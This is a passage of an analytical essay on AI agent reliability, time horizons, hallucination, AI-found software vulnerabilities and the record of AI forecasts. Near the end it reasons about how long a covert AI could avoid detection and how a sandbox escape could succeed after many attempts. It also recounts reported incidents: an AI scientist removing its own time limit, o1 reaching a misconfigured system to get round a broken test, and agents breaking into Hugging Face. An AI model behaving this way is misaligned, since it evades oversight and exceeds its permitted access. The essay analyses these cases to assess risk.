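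In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the risk of failure per minute is constant. He credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. It has an extra number, *k*, which sets how the risk changes during a task. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

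For agents with the same 50% horizon, a lower *k* means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. On tasks four times as long as that horizon, an agent with a *k* of 0.6 would succeed about 20% of the time, compared with 6% under a constant risk. But the tasks it could complete almost every time would be much shorter. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

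| Success rate required | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

These figures are calculations, and nobody has measured those in the bottom row. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

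### Why the curve can't reveal what happens inside a task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's data can't support the natural reading of Hamilton's result, that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a job. METR's curve compares separate tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure appear to drop when it doesn't.

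For example, half of all tasks might be easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half hard, with a half-life of one hour, with the risk of failure constant within each task. An agent would then succeed at 72% of one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, that rate would fall to 26% for four-hour tasks. In this example it falls only to 41%, because the agent still succeeds at most of the easy tasks while failing nearly all the hard ones. Someone looking only at the averages would think the agent had become more careful as it worked. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that the same curve is compatible even with a risk that rises during every task.

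METR reports that when GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks near its horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao notes that Nguyen and Fithian found that, across METR's data, repeated runs all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Many failures therefore reflect a lasting inability to do the particular task, whereas LeCun's formula treats them as bad luck at some step.

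Repeated runs are also evidence against a falling risk of failure. If the risk were constant within each task, an agent's ordinary 50% horizon would be four times the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the ordinary horizon is only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, which suggests that the risk rises. This inference assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than they would be as a separate short task.

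Zhao tested that assumption with an arithmetic exercise and found it false. The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B started with a digit and repeatedly multiplied by one number and added another. Each of the 100 problems had a 24-step version and a version that continued to 48 steps, and Zhao ran each version eight times. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of the 800 short runs but only 573 of the 800 long runs, although those steps were identical. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

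In these experiments, a model's accuracy on a step depended partly on how much other work surrounded that step. Measuring step accuracy on a short task and raising it to the power of the number of steps is therefore not a reliable way to predict success on a long task. Breaking a long job into short ones may help more than LeCun's formula predicts, provided each part gets the information it needs.

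### Agents that collapse after a few steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports some of the most pessimistic results, from 10,664 runs of nine models. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each point to find the next. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time on chains of two or four steps, but 20% of the time with eight steps and 7% with 16. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 100% at four steps to 67% at eight and 27% at 16. Across all the tasks, mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a mistake.

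Mittal found that a geometric law like LeCun's fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and concludes that success follows such a law. On the chain task, however, success seems to fall more abruptly. If step accuracy were constant, 20% success at eight steps would imply about 45% at four, but GPT-4o-mini scored 100% at four. Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are also unreliable. He applies an average step accuracy of 0.61 to eight-step jobs and gets 42% success, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

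Comparing different ways to supply information is more useful. Mittal removed much of the earlier history an agent could see, and success then fell faster as the jobs grew longer. Zhao's models did worse when given more material, and Sinha and colleagues found that removing history helped models without reasoning. These results need not conflict. An agent can do better without a list it doesn't need yet, or a record of its own mistakes, and still do worse if it loses track of what it has done. The advice to cut an agent's history to save money therefore looks risky, but keeping more history doesn't always help either.

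The models in Mittal's study were old or small by September 2026, when the paper appeared. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku both date from 2024, and their failure after 16 steps can't establish a limit for systems that complete tasks that take a person more than a day.

Stronger models still don't reliably do everything they are able to do. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, but only four reliably. All 14 count in a safety argument based on what the model is able to do, but a manager deciding what to delegate without checking should count only the four.

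The reliability study by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues concerns the same gap, and its consistency measure shows why a time horizon can't be used as a measure of reliability. GPT-5 failed about half of its attempts at tasks near its horizon. But it always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of those tasks, so its consistency score across all of them would be at least 0.67. Someone who knew in advance which tasks it always completed could safely delegate those.

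### Work that has no answer key

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The agents and the people timed on the same tasks have little background knowledge of the project. METR compares them to a new hire or freelance contractor and warns that a two-hour task in its tests is not the same as two hours of an experienced employee's work.

METR's November 2026 update also tested models on work that depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. An agent can't easily correct a poorly chosen research question if neither it nor any program can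 recognise the mistake.

METR (2026) had found similar weaknesses in June, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could do, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it concentrated on the wrong measures of success. METR thought the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee.

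Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. He estimates that, at 80% success, horizons based on the trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolated his version of the trend from a general index of AI ability rather than using METR's measurements, so the exact multiples are uncertain. If they are even roughly right, an eight-hour horizon on tidy tasks corresponds to about 15 minutes of real research.

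A constant gap of that size would delay long unsupervised work but not prevent it. A 33-fold increase takes about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. That argument is a better reason for doubt than LeCun's formula.

### How long the limit might last

Suppose some disaster could happen only if an AI system did a month of skilled work, about 170 hours, with no help and no fatal mistake. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. It uses the same two curves as before for the stricter requirement.

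| Requirement for a 170-hour task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% success, constant risk | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 99% success, falling risk (*k* = 0.6) | 3.9 years | 7.5 years |

The dates depend on the assumptions behind them. Progress could slow, and AI could take years longer to handle messy work than tidy software tasks. Good verifiers could also make the dates in the 99% rows earlier, since they let a system succeed without getting every step right the first time.

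The lower rows support the sceptical argument that systems able to work alone for a month with very few failures are still some years away. That argument is substantial, but it is only about timing, because the limit rises whenever error rates fall or systems get better at correcting themselves. The 99% rows also don't apply to an attacker who can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

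## The view that everyday errors say little about dangerous abilities

Many people who worry about advanced AI accept that today's systems invent citations and damage files, but think these errors are weak evidence about whether AI could do serious harm. A model that summarises a document badly may still be very good at something more dangerous, such as finding flaws in software. Developers may also make models more reliable later, in which case today's mistakes offer only temporary protection.

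### Uneven ability

A model has uneven ability if it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, released in 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. On OpenAI's internal hallucination test, where lower is better, Astra scored 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra capable enough at hacking to meet the "Critical" threshold in its policy on dangerous abilities.

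Models' abilities are uneven partly because recalling a fact and reasoning out an answer are different tasks. A model can work out the next step of a proof and check it, but it can't reason its way to a fact that its training text hardly mentioned, such as the heating value of a type of coke.

How easily a skill can be trained also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. Those three measures draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes training easier. The fourth measure, from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of data for that measure from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

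Comparing scores on different tests can exaggerate unevenness, because the scores also depend on how hard the testers made the questions. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 170 for mathematics, a record, and 164 for software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Astra is well above GPT-5's level in both, so the two abilities have largely risen together. Failure at one task is therefore some evidence about ability at another, especially if the tasks are similar. A faulty summary of a news story is much weaker evidence about hacking ability than a failure to understand a computer program.

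### Reliability as a possible last obstacle

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that errors limit what AI can do. They write in *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* that building a moon rocket takes long chains of thought with a very low error rate. They call models' tendency to make things up a big hindrance to major scientific and technological breakthroughs, and concede that errors might delay AI for years.

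They also suggest that reliability might be "the last piece of the puzzle". If so, today's errors make dangerous AI seem further away than it is, because AI systems already have every other ability they would need to be dangerous.

Their evidence on how soon that piece could arrive is mixed. A fix would be very profitable and many people are looking for one, which suggests somebody will find it soon. But people have been looking for several years, so the problem seems hard to solve. The solution might be one clever trick, or it might take an idea as important as the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

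Events since Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this in mid-2025 don't quite fit either possibility. No single fix has removed hallucinations, and the rates still vary widely among leading models. Yet AI systems have made major scientific breakthroughs, at least in mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have conceded too much to the sceptics about work that a computer can check. They also expect that somebody will eventually build more reliable AI. Present error rates can neither confirm nor refute this, because it covers every future design as well as today's models.

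### Why one success in twenty can be enough

Suppose that a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a computer can immediately check whether each one worked. The chance that 60 attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the system has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Suppose a second system gets 95% of its tasks right, but must complete 60 different tasks without a failure. Its chance of success is also 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The second system makes far fewer mistakes than the first, but it will probably fail at its job while the first will probably succeed. To have a 95% chance of getting all 60 tasks right, it could make only about one mistake in 1,170 tasks.

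The table shows how many independent attempts a system needs if one success is enough.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A very unreliable system can thus be effective if it can easily make many attempts and somebody can recognise a success. At a 5% success rate, sixty attempts produce about three right answers and 57 wrong ones, and a user who can't tell them apart gains nothing from the extra attempts. Even a fairly good check may not be enough. If it accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, it will accept 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones out of 1,000 attempts at the same success rate.

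A failed attempt can also end the whole effort, perhaps by alerting a defender. If each failure has a 10% chance of doing so, the system's chance of ever succeeding is only about 34%, even with no other limit on the number of attempts. If half of all failures end the effort, the chance of success falls to just under 10%.

Extra attempts don't help if they all fail for the same reason. A system could have an average success rate of 5% because it always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others. OpenAI's results include an example from a test in which models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Sol apparently couldn't solve most of the tasks it failed the first time. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%,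 so extra attempts let it solve nearly all of the tasks it had failed at first.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematics is well suited to repeated attempts because a failed proof harms nobody and a computer can check a finished one. In September 2026 OpenAI used an AI system to solve one of the best-known open problems in the field.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid can do this when a smooth outside force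 acts on it. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and grows longer and thinner. Its centre shrinks and speeds up without limit, although the total energy stays finite.

OpenAI used an internal model more capable than Astra. On September 1 it set many copies of the model to work as agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they do not. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used the company's coding tool, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between them. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished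 88 hours after the first agents started.

Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and checking it. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If an agent cited a theorem that doesn't exist, as ChatGPT did with the case *Varghese*, Lean would reject the proof. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Mistakes in those messages wasted time, but they could make the final result wrong only if Lean failed to catch them.

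The agents built on one another's partial results, and people decided which problem deserved more computing power, so the effort was more organised than 10,000 independent guesses. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million, went to Navier–Stokes. A government could easily pay for this many attempts at something harmful, but most criminals could not at present.

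Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using Anthropic's models to work on the Euler equations. Scientific American reports that in August they proved that the equations can blow up, and checked the proof in Lean. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about their work. It denies having seen that work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The dispute affects how original the OpenAI system's ideas were but not whether the proof is correct, and both teams made important discoveries with AI.

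OpenAI's announcement gives no hallucination rate for the internal model, but Astra, which wrote the Lean version, still hallucinates, as do the best public models. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a system can make factual errors and still do exceptionally difficult intellectual work. It is only indirect evidence about danger, because proving a theorem doesn't require dealing with opponents or the physical world.

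### From invented bug reports to real ones

Finding flaws in software is much closer to a dangerous ability, because criminals can exploit the flaws that developers want to fix. The clearest record of how AI has improved at this comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices.

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities in 2019. By mid-2025, about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", reports that AI had made up, and only about 5% had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities, he wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). In a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he examined one of the made-up reports. The faulty function it described did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the accompanying record of somebody investigating the crash was fictional.

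These reports understated AI's ability to find vulnerabilities. In August 2025 a Google team sent curl its first accurate vulnerability report that seemed to have involved AI. That autumn, two outside researchers using AI tools sent more than 400 suspected problems, few of which were complete mistakes. Stenberg wrote in April 2026 that 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI reports became common. By October invented reports were "practically gone", Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop*, although AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months.

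In the first half of 2025 curl received about two reports a week, of which 5% were genuine, or roughly one vulnerability every ten weeks. By mid-November 2026 it had confirmed 81 that year, or nearly two a week. Curl had stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, which probably discouraged some people from sending guesses but can't explain the increase in real discoveries. Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

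One reason for the improvement is that AI tools often supply a small program that triggers the fault they describe, so the sender and the maintainers can test the claim. The tools have become better at finding faults, and people have also begun using them in a way that makes false claims easier to catch.

AI vulnerability scanners still make many mistakes. On November 5, 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed only five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The service was wrong to call 40 of the 45 (89%) vulnerabilities, but it had found a real fault in 41 of them. Either figure alone would be a misleading measure of what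 the service can do.

Each report takes maintainers hours or days to assess. In October, curl began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded". An attacker has less to check, because one usable flaw may be enough and someone else has to write the fix. But maintainers can fix whatever AI finds before an attacker uses it, and almost none of curl's recent vulnerabilities were severe.

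Curl is also an example of attempts failing together. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more. Within days, a system from the security company AISLE produced 29 reports and found six new vulnerabilities, according to the company's own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Running the first two tools again might have found nothing more, but a different system succeeded. Several systems with different weaknesses can therefore be much more capable together than any one of them alone.

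The number of known software flaws has risen across the industry. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones in 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, whose counts run slightly lower, recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says searches with AI account for most of what the company is seeing.

Most of these flaws have not led to attacks. VulnCheck estimates that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of them, and in July one of its researchers said AI was still helping people find flaws more than exploit them, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. But the total number of flaws has doubled, so a steady share means twice as many are exploited. Google, which counts far fewer flaws as exploited, found 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of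 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers using high-risk flaws faster, and they think AI may be helping. Their count is better evidence of harm than the 100,000 newly recorded flaws, though it does not measure how much damage each attack did.

### A laboratory trial with novices

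The best evidence against inferring danger from high test scores comes from biology. Language models had outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, raising fears that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helped beginners in a real laboratory.

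The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

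Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The models often recommended the wrong materials and genetic sequences, and the researchers suggest that beginners may not have known enough to recognise bad advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the others became more convinced that it would have helped.

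AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and people with AI got further on average in all the main tasks. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

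The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because so few people in either group finished. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The probability of finding no significant difference was thus 64% if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% if it made no difference. The likelihood ratio is about 0.67, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against a doubling. It is stronger evidence against a tripling, for which the ratio is about 0.28.

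The trial shows that uneven ability can also make AI less dangerous than its test scores suggest. If a bad summary is poor evidence that a model can't help with biology, an excellent score on a written biology test is also poor evidence that it can help a beginner in a laboratory. Participants could try as many times as they liked, but this helped them less than it would help a mathematician, because each attempt took time and beginners often could not tell which step had gone wrong.

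The result may not apply to current AI. The trial used only models from before September 2025, and newer systems make fewer errors in some biological work. The trial also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who are better able to notice a mistake and ask for a correction. On the other hand, participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain.

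### Which harms need only one success

When an attacker needs only one break-in, the most useful measurement would be how often an AI system gets into realistic, defended computer systems within a given number of attempts, and how often defenders notice the failed ones. The flaws in those systems must be new, because a model may have seen old ones in its training data. Astra scored 100% on an older test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but 39% on a newer test made from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the newer test, so Astra's score is a very large improvement, but neither figure includes the chance of being noticed.

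Even a single success at making a biological weapon requires a series of physical steps that all have to work. Repeating a failed step takes time and materials, and finding the cause takes skill. A larger trial with current models would help settle how much AI helps beginners. By a standard formula, the trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Measuring the risk from people who already have some of the skills would require a separate trial with trained biologists.

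A system secretly working against its developers for months would have to be reliable the whole time. If it had a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that exposed it, it would have only about a 16% chance of staying hidden for 180 days. The relevant evidence would be its success rate on very long tasks that end at the first detected failure, which is a stricter test than a 50% time horizon. But some kinds of loss of control could happen much faster. A system that needed to escape a closed test environment only once could fail many times first, unless somebody noticed and stopped it.

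## How forecasts based on present errors have fared

People have been publicly forecasting AI progress long enough to roughly check whether present failures are a good guide to later abilities. Nobody seems to have done the ideal study, which would compare forecasters who reason from current failures with those who extrapolate trends. Existing scorecards instead group people by occupation or grade one person's claims. Even so, people who predicted that a particular flaw would last have often been right, while those who expected slow progress have mostly been wrong.

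### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

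| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
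| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most. His March 2025 essay argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of repeating company hype. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within the range he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. The faster rate continued. He also did not realize that going from 2% to 4% on a test takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. In both cases he would have done better to follow the recent trend more closely.

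The trend did not extend to everything. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Revenue is a weak measure of ability, though it shows that customers will pay for systems that make mistakes.

Another group of forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The group clearly missed only on the hacking test Cybench, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. The typical member of this group expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd, a bullish member of a different panel, expected a year later. Whether forecasters underestimated AI therefore depends a great deal on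 which forecasters took part and when they answered.

METR's staff also forecast well in an informal poll around the end of 2025. METR had recently measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Twelve staff members gave an average probability of 68% that the longest horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, which is more than 16 but less than 32.

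With a doubling time of seven months, 2 hours 42 minutes would have grown to about nine hours in a year, and with a doubling time of four months, to about 22 hours. The staff were in effect predicting the faster trend. Their success is less precise than it looks because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the uncertainty range around 27 hours includes both thresholds.

Extrapolation can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

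In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect that in 2027 a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A forecast that changes this much because of one uncertain estimate about one company deserves little confidence, even when the forecasters have recently done better than most.

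### What AI was not supposed to do yet

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. According to Todd, the median forecast from more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024 was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast.

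A later panel was also surprised. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. If the yearly chance had been constant over those 15 years, the chance in the first ten months would have been about 5%. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

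A failure at a particular task can disappear just as quickly. Every model failed the hardest problem in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In July 2026 several AI systems got full marks on that year's paper. Ajeya Cotra of METR had given AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest 2026 problem. This was one of ten forecasts she made in January and scored in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

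Her other forecasts had mixed results. She had given AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference during the year. By August, AI agents had resolved more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Several people told her that the agents still could not explain their work well enough to write such a paper, so she called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit".

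Cotra had also given AI a 20% chance of organising a typical wedding for 100 guests, including finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and photographers, and tracking the seating. Nothing close to this had happened by August, although people would certainly pay for it. She blames weak reliability and judgement. It was still unclear whether AI could organise even a children's party for 20 guests, which she had thought 80% likely. A forecast based on present errors would have done well here. Overall, though, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

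### The doubts that held up

Marcus was wrong about mathematics, but he was right that hallucination would persist. He predicted "no robust solution to hallucinations" in 2024, and the same prediction would have come true in 2025 and so far in 2026. He did not say what error rate would count as a solution, but by any ordinary standard hallucination remains unsolved. When the top model on AA-Omniscience doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time rather than declining to answer.

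*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is a much larger check of Marcus's record. It covers 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts, which Claude and ChatGPT scored against the evidence available on March 2, 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he was most accurate when he pointed to a specific technical fault. Using language models to grade a critic of language models is an odd method, though the obvious bias would be against him. The scores also don't reflect the Navier–Stokes proof, which came six months later.

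Many AI researchers shared his doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed the field for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Around 60% of respondents disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. When the report was written, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

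These doubts about factuality have held up, although recall has improved a great deal since. Respondents were less clearly right about how to make AI more factual. Seventy-three percent rated research on new neural-network designs as important or very important for this, more than for any other approach, but recall has so far improved without a replacement for the transformer.

The survey's better-known result, reported in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability in all areas. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics.

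Nobody can yet say whether that opinion is right, because there is no agreement that AGI exists and the question set no deadline. The question also didn't define what counts as scaling up a current approach. If a company reached AGI mainly by giving language models far more practice on problems with checkable answers, people could disagree about whether that was scaling or a new method. Even if the 76% are right about AGI, that would not be much comfort, since neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor the attack on Hugging Face required human-level ability in every area.

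### Moving the goalposts

Forecasts are harder to grade when people change their minds about what a milestone means. Scott Alexander makes this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, written in 2024 when OpenAI's o1 was new. He starts with tests of intelligence. In the 1970s, some scientists thought a machine that beat people at chess would be truly intelligent, but when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it seemed to be only a fast search program. In the 2010s, several AI researchers said a machine would need real understanding to work out what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to. After a GPT model did it easily, they suggested that it had seen the examples in training.

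Alexander thinks the same thing is happening to signs of danger. He writes that in 2010 people would have named as signs an AI lying to users, doing things its creators never intended, editing its code to gain power, and hacking out of a test environment. By 2024 AI had done a version of each, and each had a dull explanation. An "AI scientist" from the Japanese company Sakana removed its time limit because its coding tool worked by showing a model an error and asking for a fix, and the error was that time had run out. OpenAI's o1 model got around a broken hacking test by using a part of the computer it was not supposed to reach, which staff had misconfigured.

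He concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to break out of their computers but treats it as one more problem for the security department. LeCun's "zero concerns" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and his complaint about leaky sandboxes fit this prediction well.

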